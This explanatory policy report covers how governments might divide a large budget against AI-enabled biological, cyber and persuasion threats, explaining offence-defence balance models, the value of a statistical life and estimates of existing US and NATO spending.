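# Defence spending against AI-enabled biological, cyber and persuasion threats: offence-defence balance and the division of a large public budget

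## What are the three threats, and what is already spent against them?

Government spending on defence against AI-enabled threats aims to make attacks that use artificial intelligence fail more often or do less damage. The three main threats here are biological weapons, attacks on computer systems and large-scale manipulation of opinion. Governments had programmes against all three long before modern AI, including vaccine stockpiles, security teams for government networks and offices that expose foreign propaganda. AI may change how many people can mount an attack and how effective the attack is. A large government could spend tens of billions of dollars a year on the response, but it would have to split the money among threats that have little in common.

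### The threats and the people behind them

An AI-enabled biological threat is the deliberate release of a disease-causing organism or a toxin by someone who relied on an AI system for part of the work. The AI's contribution is usually called uplift, meaning how much better a person does a task with AI than without it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, states that current systems can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. Several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It is unclear how much the need for materials and equipment still holds those novices back.

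States with weapons programmes need AI least, since they can hire specialists. AI's help matters more to small groups and individuals who have a motive but no training. Criminals who want money have little use for an epidemic, except for extortion. Biological attacks would cause no deaths in most years, but a single attack could kill many people across several countries, because some agents spread from person to person. Budget offices handle this kind of risk badly, because the expected loss is a very small probability multiplied by a very large number, and there are too few past attacks to estimate either.

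A cyber threat is AI-enabled when the attacker uses AI to find software flaws, write malicious code or run part of a break-in. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already do this, according to Bengio and colleagues. In June 2026 the Five Eyes cyber security agencies, which serve Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, warned that AI lowers the barriers for attackers and shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its first use in an attack. They expect this change within months. Defenders therefore have more reason to shorten the patch gap, the time between a flaw's discovery and its repair on affected machines. The losses are frequent and mostly economic: ransoms, stolen data and days of lost work. Attacks on hospitals or water supplies can also kill, and many of these targets are trailing-edge organisations, which have old systems and few security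 staff.

AI-enabled persuasion is a threat when it uses deception or covert means to change what many people believe or do. Examples include invented personas, synthetic video and AI conversations tailored to each listener. States, political groups, fraudsters and occasionally individuals with a cause run such campaigns. Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues found that AI-written content can match human-written content at changing beliefs in experiments, and that real-world use for manipulation was documented but not yet widespread. The harm is political and diffuse, such as a loss of trust or a shift in votes that nobody can measure afterwards, and there is no agreed unit for comparing it with deaths or financial losses.

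The three threats overlap. A scammer who clones a voice to talk an accountant into a bank transfer uses persuasion to commit a crime, and Bengio and colleagues classify this as criminal activity, separately from political influence. A cyber break-in can supply the documents for an influence campaign. It makes sense to divide the budget by type of loss, so that fraud counts as economic damage and the money for countering persuasion goes to preventing political harm.

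### Five stages of defence

Defences differ in when they act. Some keep an attack from starting, some make it fail, and some limit or repair the damage.

| Stage | Purpose | Biology | Cyber | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Keep the attack from starting | Synthesis screening: checks on orders for made-to-order DNA, and on the people who place them, before shipment | Arrests, sanctions, limits on access to the most capable tools | Sanctions on covert operators, disclosure rules for synthetic content |
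| Hardening | Make the target harder to hurt | Clean indoor air, respirators | Strong login checks, repair of known flaws, removal of old systems | Media education |
| Detection | Notice the attack early | Disease surveillance, early-warning networks | Monitoring of networks for odd behaviour | Tools that spot synthetic media, investigators who trace covert campaigns |
| Response | Limit harm while the attack runs | Contact tracing, quarantine, medical countermeasures | Isolation of infected systems, backup operations | Public exposure, removal of fake accounts |
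| Recovery | Restore normal life and learn from the event | Care for survivors, fresh stockpiles | Restoration from offline backups | Corrections, notices to those deceived |

A medical countermeasure is a vaccine, drug or diagnostic test for use against a disease agent. Clean air and respirators are instead forms of pathogen-agnostic defence, which works whatever the agent is. The persuasion column as a whole is called information defence.

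Bengio and colleagues define a resilient society as one that can resist a shock, absorb what gets through, recover afterwards and adapt before the next one. Resistance corresponds roughly to prevention and hardening in the five-stage scheme, and absorption to detection and response. Adaptation, meaning lasting changes that make society less vulnerable, falls under recovery in that scheme. Bengio and colleagues present resilience as a further layer behind the safeguards that AI companies build into their models, because they expect those safeguards to fail sometimes.

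The value of each stage depends on the others. A stockpile of vaccine does little good if no one notices the outbreak for a month. Sectors also depend on one another. Bengio and colleagues recount that after Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work. So the marginal return on any one defence, the expected loss avoided by the next dollar spent on it, depends on what the government has already bought elsewhere.

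### Why the market does not do this by itself

Private buyers spend on protection until spending more would cost them more than it benefits them, but most of these defences also benefit other people. An office that filters its air lowers the odds of infection for its workers' families and fellow train passengers. A volunteer who repairs a flaw in free software protects the companies that use it. A vaccine against an agent that may never appear has almost no buyer except the state. Economists call the benefit to others that the buyer isn't paid for an externality. Bengio and colleagues likewise attribute underinvestment in resilience to diffuse benefits, which lead each party to leave the job to others. AI developers also bear only some of the cost of the risks their systems create.

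Besides spending directly, governments can promise to buy a product that does not exist yet, give tax credits, or use liability law and insurance to make those who cause harm pay for it. These tools work best where it is clear who owns the asset or who caused the damage, as in much of cybersecurity. Banks already spend heavily on their own protection, so a subsidy would mostly replace money they would have spent anyway. The argument for public money is stronger for a rural hospital's computers, and strongest for epidemics, where one party's neglect can harm a whole population. Public opinion has no owner who could buy protection for it, but many citizens have reason to distrust protection supplied by the state.

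Little voluntary funding is specifically for resilience to AI. Bengio and colleagues list a $2 million fund from Microsoft and OpenAI and up to £4 million in grants from Britain's AI Security Institute. The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge is far larger but also covers other causes. By comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024.

### Present spending

No single set of accounts covers spending against all three threats, so the table gives the closest official or industry figures. Fiscal 2027 has just started, because American fiscal years begin in October.

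The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) is the US health department's emergency arm, and its *Operating Plan for FY 2026* (2026) gives its total for that year. ASPR includes BARDA, which funds the development and purchase of medical countermeasures, and the Strategic National Stockpile. *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports the BARDA and stockpile budgets. The Congressional Research Service (2026) covers the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and the American Society for Microbiology's *Federal Science and Public Health Funding Page* covers the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). The only government-wide count, in the Office of Management and Budget's *Report to Congress on Biodefense Activities* (2023), is older and puts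 the requests of 16 departments and agencies at about $11 billion.

The figures in the cyber rows come from the Biden administration's last budget request, for fiscal 2025, and from a 2025 forecast by the market research firm Gartner. They are round numbers, useful only for showing the scale of spending.

| Category | Amount | Year and status | Request for fiscal 2027 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
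| US biodefence, government-wide | about $11bn | Fiscal 2023, request | – | Office of Management and Budget |
| ASPR | $3.69bn | Fiscal 2026, operating plan | about $3.3bn | ASPR; ASPR |
| BARDA (within ASPR) | $1.8bn | Fiscal 2026 | – | CIDRAP |
| Strategic National Stockpile (within ASPR) | $0.75bn | Fiscal 2026 | – | CIDRAP |
| CDC, core public health programmes | $9.23bn | Fiscal 2026, enacted | $5.49bn | Congressional Research Service |
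| NIAID | $6.5bn | Fiscal 2026 | $4.75bn | American Society for Microbiology |
| US federal cybersecurity, civilian | about $13bn | Fiscal 2025, request | – | White House budget |
| US military cyber activities | about $14.5bn | Fiscal 2025, request | – | Defense Department budget |
| US information defence (State Department's Global Engagement Center) | about $0.06bn | 2024, the year it closed | – | State Department |
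| European information defence | no common budget line | – | – | – |
| Information security, all buyers worldwide | about $213bn | 2025, forecast | – | Gartner |

The biological figure depends on which agencies are counted. ASPR alone accounts for less than $4 billion. Adding CDC and NIAID brings the total above $19 billion, but that includes much ordinary public health and basic research unrelated to weapons. The government-wide figure of $11 billion lies in between, and the health department accounts for 59 percent of it. Cyber defence spending is also hard to isolate, because the military figure includes offensive operations. European governments spread their information defence over foreign ministries, election authorities and schools, and media literacy lessons appear in no security budget. Even with a generous allowance for these counting problems, American spending on information defence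 looks tiny beside spending on biological and cyber defence.

Most of the budget requests for fiscal 2027 propose cuts. Part of the proposed fall in CDC's budget comes from moving several of its programmes elsewhere, so the actual cut would be smaller. The health agencies, however, estimate that they need more money. ASPR (2026) put the requirement for 2025 to 2029 at $66.9 billion, half of which, $33.5 billion, would go unfunded if budgets stayed at the level proposed for fiscal 2026. CIDRAP reports that the agencies want $53.5 billion for the last three of those years, compared with $20 billion under flat funding. Most of the increase would go to BARDA, whose budget would rise from $1.8 billion to $13.7 billion in a single year.

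That estimate deserves some caution because the agencies that would receive the money drew it up without regard to competing priorities. It also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear threats, natural pandemics and drug-resistant infections, so it is not the cost of defending against AI-enabled biological threats alone. Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations told CIDRAP that the document lacks a cohesive plan, and that agencies with overlapping duties will struggle to set priorities if Congress grants less than the full sum.

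### What "very large" means

Thirty billion dollars a year would be about eight times ASPR's whole budget and three times the yearly cost of the Apollo Program for Biodefense, an ambitious plan that a US commission proposed in 2021. But it would be only about 2 percent of what the United States, its European allies and Canada spend on defence. *Defence Spending* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, puts this year's US spending at $850 billion and that of the European allies and Canada at $634 billion, both in 2021 prices.

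The most obvious place to look for new money on that scale is the pledge NATO allies made at The Hague in 2025 to invest 5 percent of GDP a year by 2035. NATO splits this into at least 3.5 percent for core defence and up to 1.5 percent for broader security, which covers critical infrastructure, networks, civil preparedness and resilience, innovation, and the defence industry. Spain negotiated an exemption (CSIS, *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?*, 2026), and the allies will review the plan in 2029. The Atlantic Council's *NATO needs to define the substance of its 1.5 percent pledge* calculates that 1.5 percent of the allies' combined GDP of about $55 trillion is roughly $825 billion a year, of which $390 billion would come from allies other than the United States.

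Most biological and civilian cyber defence would have to fit in the smaller share, the 1.5 percent. NATO excludes civil defence from its definition of core spending, while military cyber commands count towards the 3.5 percent, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet. A ministry that bought respirators for nurses could plausibly book them under the 1.5 percent.

But the 1.5 percent is an accounting category with no dedicated fund. NATO had no standard definition of which civilian spending counts when the pledge began, and The Record reported worries about creative bookkeeping from the start. The Atlantic Council urged NATO to define the categories so that allies would not already have met the goal. In July 2026, NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) predicted that 17 allies would meet it this year, nine years early, but ICDS points out that the official spending figures leave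 this category out, which makes the claim hard to check. The same week, NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said total investment was already at 4 percent of GDP (Tekin 2026, *NATO summit in Ankara 'tremendously successful,' says alliance chief*). Core spending is a little under 3 percent of the allies' combined GDP. If Rutte's figure uses the same base, about 1 percent of GDP, or some $550 billion, already counts as broader security. Much of that is probably existing spending on roads, ports and factories, relabelled. A defence minister who hopes to pay for clean air or software repair out of the pledge will find that other spending already fills most of it.

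### How little anyone has measured

Spending figures do not show what the money achieves, and Bengio and colleagues report little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against AI-related harms. The examples they give come from threats that did not involve AI. Incident response in cybersecurity is fairly mature, while software that detects AI-generated content is at an early stage. They name two main gaps. The first is knowledge of the risks themselves, because methods for testing AI systems are young and data on real harms is thin, especially for failures that arise when AI interacts with hospitals, banks or schools. The second is evaluation, since nobody has systematically tested many of the defences. The first gap makes the second worse, because it is hard to design a measure, let alone judge it, without knowing which attack it has to stop. Bengio and colleagues make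 no spending recommendations.

In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, a first attempt at measurement, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) proposed that countries track indicators of how exposed they are to a threat, how well they could cope in its immediate aftermath, and what they are doing to lower the risk over the longer term. They tried this on Australia, for cyber attacks and for chemical and biological attacks. For biology they could use an existing health security index with detailed scores, but they found no cyber index with usable detail. In neither case could they say whether Australia's defences were adequate, because no one has defined what would count as adequate. They could still identify things worth fixing, including medical stockpiles, checks on purchases of biological materials, and the government's own adherence to good security practice.

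## What is the offence-defence balance, and how is it measured?

The offence-defence balance is how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with what a defender must spend to stop the attack. It is one way to judge whether a country's defences are adequate. The idea comes from the study of war between states. In the 1970s the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that when attacking is easy, states have more reason to fear each other and to strike first. Later writers applied the idea to computer security, and more recently to AI and biotechnology.

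### The cost ratio

In 1998 Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined the offence-defence balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Their definition is the usual starting point. If a state must spend $3 million to overcome an army that cost $1 million, the balance is 3:1 and favours the defender. A ratio below 1:1 favours the attacker. In a cyber attack the goal is to break into a network rather than take territory, but the ratio is calculated the same way.

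As an example with made-up figures, suppose a group of hospitals spends $2 million a year on computer security, and a criminal gang would need to spend $500,000 to break in. The ratio of the gang's cost to the hospitals' is 1:4, which strongly favours the gang. The hospitals then double their spending to $4 million, which raises the gang's cost to $1.5 million and improves the ratio to only 3:8. If the gang expects a ransom of $1 million, the attack is no longer profitable, and the extra $2 million saves the hospitals the $10 million that a break-in would cost them in lost work and repairs. Someone who looked only at the ratio might miss this and conclude that defending hospitals is hopeless.

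The total ratio compares the total amount the attacker must spend with the total the defender spends. A budget office needs the marginal ratio, which is how much the attacker's cost rises with the next dollar of defence. The hospitals' original $2 million added 25 cents to the gang's cost for every dollar spent, and the extra $2 million added 50 cents. The total ratio can also be high when there is little reason to spend more, as with a bank that already costs more to rob than its contents are worth.

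The marginal return depends on the marginal ratio, but also on how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do. A government also has to consider attacker substitution, since the gang may move on to a less defended hospital. This makes the saving to the country smaller than the saving to the hospitals that paid for defence.

### From ratios to probabilities

A cost ratio treats success as all or nothing, but real attacks succeed with some probability. Economists model this with a contest success function, which gives the chance that an attack succeeds based on what the attacker and defender each invest. According to *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), the Tullock function is perhaps the most studied of these, and economists first used it to analyse competition for political favours. It gives the attacker's chance of success as A/(A + D), where A is the attacker's investment and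 D is the defender's.

With $10 million on each side, the attacker succeeds half the time. Another $10 million of defence cuts the chance to 33 percent, and $10 million more cuts it to 25 percent. Suppose a successful attack would cost $100 million. When each side spends $10 million, the next dollar of defence avoids about $2.50 of expected loss, but when the defender spends $30 million, it avoids only about 63 cents. The defender should stop at about $21.6 million, where the next dollar avoids one dollar of expected loss. The attacker will then still succeed 32 percent of the time. If the loss were $10 billion, the stopping point would be about $306 million and the remaining chance about 3 percent. Even a well-chosen budget therefore leaves some chance of a successful attack, though a much smaller one when the potential loss is much larger.

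These sums hold the attacker's spending fixed, but attackers respond. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, built a model in which both sides invest in AI, the attacker an amount a and the defender an amount d. The attacker's investment makes attacks stronger, and it also makes the defender's tools less effective, because attackers learn to evade whatever defences they meet. The chance of a breach is

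q = q₀h(a) / [q₀h(a) + (1 − q₀)(1 + δ(a)·d·s)]

Here q₀ is the chance of a breach before either side uses AI, and h(a) is the growth in attack strength. The effectiveness of each unit of defence is δ(a), which falls as the attacker invests more, and s is a scaling factor. Bono then divides the effect of one more unit of attack on q by the effect of one more unit of defence. He calls the result the arms race ratio, which is a version of the marginal balance. When it is below 1, another unit of defence lowers q by more than another unit of attack raises it.

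In Bono's model, this ratio gets worse for the defender as the defender spends more, partly because of ordinary diminishing returns and partly because a larger defence gives the attacker more to gain from undermining it. Under his assumptions, the contest still reaches a stable outcome. Attackers give up AI attacks as no longer worthwhile if they can undermine the defences only a little, but both sides keep spending heavily if attackers can undermine them a lot. Bono measures a and d as intensities of AI use, so a treasury would need to know what a unit costs each side before it could apply the result.

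He also argues, without deriving it formally, that firms together spend too much on private protection and too little on sharing information about attacks. A firm that protects itself better mostly diverts the attacker to someone else, whereas shared information helps everyone. If he is right, a public dollar for shared information could be worth more than the same dollar given to one firm for its own defences.

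### What happens when both sides spend more

AI can lower the cost of attack and defence at the same time, so anyone planning a long-term budget has to consider what happens when both sides grow in the same proportion. The Tullock function can't help with this, because doubling both A and D leaves the attacker's chance of success unchanged. Some older definitions of the balance contain the same assumption, so if $3 million is just enough to beat $1 million, $6 million must be just enough to beat $2 million.

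Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) dropped this assumption in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* and proposed two measures that can change with the level of spending. "Ratio-for-success" is the defender's investment divided by the smallest attacking investment that achieves a chosen degree of success. "Success-from-a-ratio" is how well the attacker does when the two investments stay in a fixed proportion, such as one to one. On both measures a higher number means an easier attack, the reverse of Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio.

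Garfinkel and Dafoe found a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling, in which equal growth in both sides' investment first helps the attacker and later the defender. For example, an invader can go round a wall that covers half a border. A wall along the whole border costs twice as much but is worth far more than twice as much. Their historical example is the Maginot Line, which France did not extend along its Belgian border, partly because of the cost. They think France would plausibly have done notably better in 1940 if both sides had had twice the resources.

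Garfinkel and Dafoe work this out with a model of an invasion along a front with a fixed number of points. The attacker needs a local advantage to break through, and only so many troops can usefully fight at one point. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly, while the attacker fills as many points as it can. Garfinkel and Dafoe's graphs assume ten points, room for at most one unit of force at each, and an attacker that needs twice the defender's strength at a point. If each side has one unit, 0.8 units break through. This rises to 1.2 with two or three units each, falls back to 0.8 with four, and reaches zero with five. The model leaves out reinforcements and assumes that every point is alike, but they report that reasonable changes to the assumptions don't remove this rise and fall.

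In their second model, which is closer to present concerns, an attacker and a defender both search a system containing N unknown flaws. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect to have A × (N − D)/N usable flaws. The assumptions are that the two sides' discoveries are independent, that nobody adds new flaws during the search, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort until no flaws are left to find.

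In another made-up example of the same idea, a system has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds each flaw with probability p. The probability that the attacker finds a particular flaw and the defender misses it is p(1 − p). The chance that the attacker knows of at least one unrepaired flaw is therefore 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^100.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw (p) | Expected number of flaws only the attacker holds | Chance that the attacker holds at least one |
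|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | almost 100% |
| 50% | 25 | almost 100% |
| 90% | 9 | almost 100% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

If one flaw is enough for the attacker, defenders who find 90 percent of the flaws are hardly better off than defenders who find 10 percent. Almost all the improvement comes from finding the last few percent. Spending on defence can still be justified, because more defence always helps against a given level of attack. The table doesn't isolate this effect because it shows both sides improving together. If the attacker keeps finding 50 percent of the flaws while the defender goes from finding 90 to 99 to 99.9 percent, the attacker's chance of success falls from 99 to 39 to 5 percent.

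Under the Tullock function, the first dollars of defence do the most good, so it makes sense to spread money across many systems. When the attacker needs only one gap, closing the last gaps does the most good, and a government might do better to protect a few systems fully than many partially. This conclusion weakens if the last flaws are much harder to find than the earlier ones, or if there is a second layer of defence. If a second barrier makes nine in ten of the attacker's flaws useless, and both sides find the same share p of the flaws, the attacker's chance of success is about 92 percent at p = 0.5, 60 percent at 0.9 and 9 percent at 0.99. Finding flaws therefore makes a substantial difference at a much lower p than it would without the barrier.

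The result also depends on other assumptions. If both sides use similar automated tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe show helps the defender. If programmers add new flaws faster than anyone finds them, the defender never reaches the safe end of the table. The defender must also fix the flaws it finds. A defender who finds 99.9 percent of the flaws but repairs only nine in ten of those leaves about ten open, and an attacker who searches just as well will almost certainly find at least one of these. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that an organisation gets the defenders' later advantage only if it invests in defence.

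### When the pattern should hold

Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together are enough to produce offensive-then-defensive scaling. A fully defended point must be safe. With enough money, the defender must be able to defend every point fully. With less money, some points must remain exploitable. Finally, the whole attack must fail if it fails everywhere, and achieve something if it succeeds anywhere.

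Missile defence probably does not meet the second condition. If there is one interceptor for each incoming missile and each interceptor hits its target 90 percent of the time, then on average one missile gets through when ten are fired and ten get through when a hundred are fired, so equal growth keeps helping the attacker. The defender would need something like a solid wall of interceptors, which Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt is possible because the interceptors would get in each other's way. They think defence against drone swarms might work better, since drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn.

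They left attacks with pathogens and attacks that work by deceiving people for future work, so the pattern found in a model of software flaws may not hold for biology or persuasion. The conditions still show what to look for. A vaccine covers only one point of attack, whereas pathogen-agnostic defences might cover many. With persuasion, it is hard even to define a fully defended point, because people who have heard a correction can still change their minds later.

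Garfinkel and Dafoe also distinguish three ways in which technology can change a balance. It can create a new kind of conflict, as computers did. It can change what a given investment achieves, as machine guns did for infantry. It can also increase the amount both sides invest, and AI stands out here because copying software costs little. A government that watches only for new kinds of attack could miss a large change in the number of ordinary ones.

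### One balance or many?

The discussion so far has assumed one attacker, one defender and one aim. The Course Correct, an essay series on misconceptions about the balance, argues that there is no single balance. It gives three cases in which the technology is the same. A country would have to spend three times as much as its mountainous neighbour to take half of the neighbour's territory, but only as much as the neighbour to take all of it, because the neighbour's small population would be spread too thinly. A different neighbour with an exposed coast would have to spend twice as much as its attacker to defend itself.

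Spending on defence against one threat can also make another attack more likely. The essay imagines a country that builds walls against one neighbour. Another neighbour has biological weapons but has never used them, for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people, and the walls remove that fear. Missile defence raises a similar worry between nuclear powers, since a state that can stop a counterattack has less to fear from striking first. When either side might attack, the essay also considers the balance in each direction. If one country needs three times its rival's defence spending to attack, while the rival needs only a sixth of that country's defence spending to attack in return, multiplying 3:1 by 1:6 gives 1:2. The overall balance between them therefore favours attack, even though one country's defence is strong.

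How much this objection matters depends on the attacker. A lone bioterrorist or a ransomware gang is always the attacker, and The Course Correct accepts that it makes sense to treat the government as the defender against terrorists of this kind. The objection is much more serious for rival states, because each can read the other's preparations as plans for an attack, although cleaner air in schools is unlikely to be read that way.

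*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people use the term "offence-defence balance" for the stability of relations between states, the extent of damage, and the difficulty or efficiency of attack. It recommends asking how AI shifts the balance rather than which side the balance favours, since governments would want to push it further towards defence in either case. This fits the marginal view. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites the political scientist Rebecca Slayton's point that the balance depends on the cost of building and running capable organisations, and that this cost falls unevenly, so a large bank and a small water utility can have very different balances against the same attacker.

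The measured balance can also depend on what counts as success. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports contests in which AI agents attacked and defended computers at the same time. When a defence counted only if the service also stayed available, there was no statistically significant difference between the defenders' success rate and the attackers' rate of getting in. The contests used 2025 agents and lasted 15 minutes, so the result is a poor guide to a hospital that needs months to replace a system.

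In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) treat society as a whole as the defended party, which suits decisions about a public budget better than framing the balance as a contest between two states. They regard most AI systems as neither offensive nor defensive in themselves, because the same system can help attackers in one field and defenders in another. Which side benefits more depends on the system's abilities, who can use it, how easily they can modify it, how it spreads, its safeguards and the society it enters. They still think attackers often have the easier job, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything.

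### Does the balance ever change?

A broader objection is that new technology rarely shifts the balance. Since the 1970s the price of computing has fallen by about seven orders of magnitude, yet cyber attacks have not overwhelmed the internet. The price of reading a human genome has fallen by six orders of magnitude, with no visible rise in biological attacks. The share of people who die in war has swung widely since 1400 but shows almost no long-run trend. Sceptics suggest that most attackers also have to defend themselves, so a technology that helps either attack or defence does little to change who wins. On this view, anyone who predicts that AI will greatly change the balance needs strong evidence.

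Critics reply that these figures don't measure the balance. Deaths in war depend on how long governments are willing to fight, and the First World War killed enormous numbers of people even though defenders had the advantage. The internet looks safe partly because people put valuable things online only once they could protect them. The balance did move a long way in encryption. In the Second World War, teams of experts could break a major power's codes, whereas today anyone can download encryption that probably no government can break directly. The historical record also has a selection problem, since only a surviving civilisation could look back and find that nothing had destroyed it.

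The critics have the stronger argument about budgets. A stable loss rate may be the result of heavy spending on defence, so it can't show that the spending is unnecessary. Even if the balance always returns to normal, deaths from epidemics could rise a thousandfold before it does. The sceptics' point about mutual defence is also weakest for terrorists, who may have little to protect. But the sceptics' evidence is a good reason not to assume that a cheaper tool automatically leads to more attacks, since somebody still has to want to use it.

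### Speeding up defence

Defensive acceleration is the doctrine that governments, companies and researchers should develop protective technologies faster than dangerous ones mature. The Course Correct associates it mainly with Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, and identifies the same principle in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's older concept of differential technology development. The case for it is strongest when trial and error is too dangerous. For example, nobody can release a catastrophic pathogen to see which precautions work. Controlling every machine that makes DNA is also difficult, but an attack would do less harm in a country that had vaccines and treatments ready.

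The Course Correct accepts much of this but objects to what it calls "naive defensive acceleration", the belief that inventing enough defensive technology will make people safe more or less by itself. It would give more weight to alliances, investigation of threats and institutions that can stop attackers. A large public budget can pay for these too, so the objection is mostly about how to divide the money.

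Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose that society distribute dual-use technology widely if it mainly helps defenders, and restrict it if it mainly helps attackers and could lead to catastrophe. They would restrict AI that can engineer weapons of mass destruction. Defences against a new pathogen take time to develop while the disease spreads, and infrastructure operators often leave known software flaws open for years. They also warn against counting on money to reverse an attacker's advantage. The Strategic Defense Initiative, the American programme of the 1980s to intercept nuclear missiles, cost a great deal and never produced a reliable shield, which is roughly what Garfinkel and Dafoe's missile model would predict.

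The rule is easy to apply to a respirator, which is of little use to an attacker, but much harder to apply to a program that finds software flaws. Bengio and colleagues cite such programs as defensive tools that may also help attackers, and they list how to steer the balance towards safety as an open question. If offensive-then-defensive scaling holds, the same program could belong in the restricted group while defenders use it little and in the other group once they use it everywhere, so a fixed label would be wrong at one time or the other. Differential access means giving defenders a powerful AI system earlier or more fully than everyone else. It is meant to delay attackers during the dangerous period, and its value depends on how much defenders can repair before attackers catch up.

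### Questions for each threat

Biology, cyber and persuasion differ too much to rank with a single number. Six questions cover most of what budget planners need to know about each.

- How much does it cost to mount a first serious attack, in money, skill and materials? AI matters most where missing skill was what kept people out.
- How much does defence cost, and who has to pay? A measure that one agency can buy is easier to carry out than one that needs action from thousands of small organisations.
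- How fast can each side move? The relevant comparison is between the time an attack takes to do its damage and the time defenders need to notice and respond.
- How large is the attack surface, meaning all the points an attacker could use, and can defenders realistically cover it all?
- How much failure can each side tolerate? A fraudster can fail a thousand times and try again, while a single failure to contain an epidemic could be a disaster.
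- What happens when both sides have more to spend? Here the government needs to know whether its next dollar reduces the loss, moves the attack elsewhere or mainly leads the attacker to spend more.

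## How large should the budget be?

A government can set its total budget by the same rule as a single defender, which is to keep spending until the next dollar avoids only one dollar of expected loss. To apply this rule when the losses include deaths, a budget office must express the deaths in dollars.

### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists would then put the value of a statistical life at $10 million. This figure applies to small changes in risk, so it doesn't imply that a person would accept $10 million in exchange for certain death.

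Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways to estimate the value of a statistical life. Researchers can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or observe what they pay for bicycle helmets and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. American agencies rely mainly on wages. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 dollars, up from $9.1 million in 2012, because prices and incomes have risen. Many economists still use $10 million as a round number.

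Suppose a programme cuts the yearly chance of an event that kills a million people by 0.1 percentage points. That prevents 1,000 expected deaths a year, which is worth $10 billion if preventing one death is worth $10 million. The government should therefore pay at most $10 billion a year for the programme, but the right amount may be much less. If the first $3 billion cuts the chance by 0.09 points (worth $9 billion) and the next $3 billion cuts it by only 0.01 (worth $1 billion), the programme as a whole is worth more than it costs, but the government should stop after the first $3 billion.

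Deaths need to be counted separately from lost output, or the estimate will understate the harm from an epidemic. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* points out that most people would pay far more to avoid a 5 percent chance of dying than a 5 percent drop in consumption. Most cyber losses are already measured in dollars, but political harm has no agreed unit, so the rule can't yet set a budget for countering manipulation.

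### The case for tens of billions a year

Shulman and Thornley apply the test to American spending on global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: 10 percent for an AI catastrophe, 3 percent for an engineered pandemic and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one is 17 percent over the century, or about 1.85 percent per decade if the risk stays constant. An average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

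Their proposed package would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. Its largest parts are the Biden administration's 2023 biodefence plan, at about $176 billion over ten years, and a national network for detecting new pathogens in wastewater and waterways, at about $122 billion. They allow up to $10 billion each for nuclear risk and for AI safety and governance.

They assume that the package would cut the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage point, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the low end of the Transportation Department's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. The government pays now and the benefit comes later, so they discount it at 7 percent a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion. About 80 percent of that goes to Americans alive today. The sum excludes benefits to people in other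 countries.

These assumptions are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. With the department's central value for 2021 and a discount rate of 3 percent, the ratio rises above 20.

However, the package is a poor guide to the total budget for all three threats. About $300 billion of the itemised $320 billion would go to biology, and nothing would go to general cyber defence or to countering persuasion. More than half of the risk in the calculation comes from AI itself. Ord's figures put the risk from engineered pandemics at only about 0.3 percent a decade, so the biological measures would have to remove a third of that risk to achieve the 0.1-point reduction alone. The relevant risk is higher, because Ord's 3 percent a century covers only pandemics from which humanity never recovers.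 The measures would therefore have to remove a smaller share, but this is still a demanding target.

Shulman and Thornley make a less speculative argument in a footnote. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of such a pandemic by a fifth, from about 1 percent to 0.8 percent, would be worth $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures would cost. Pandemics this bad have occurred about once a century, but that frequency is based on very few events, and the one-fifth reduction is a judgement. Even so, this is the best argument for a large biological budget, because it does not depend on forecasting an unprecedented attack. Any protection against deliberate releases would be an additional benefit.

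### Jones's model of existential risk

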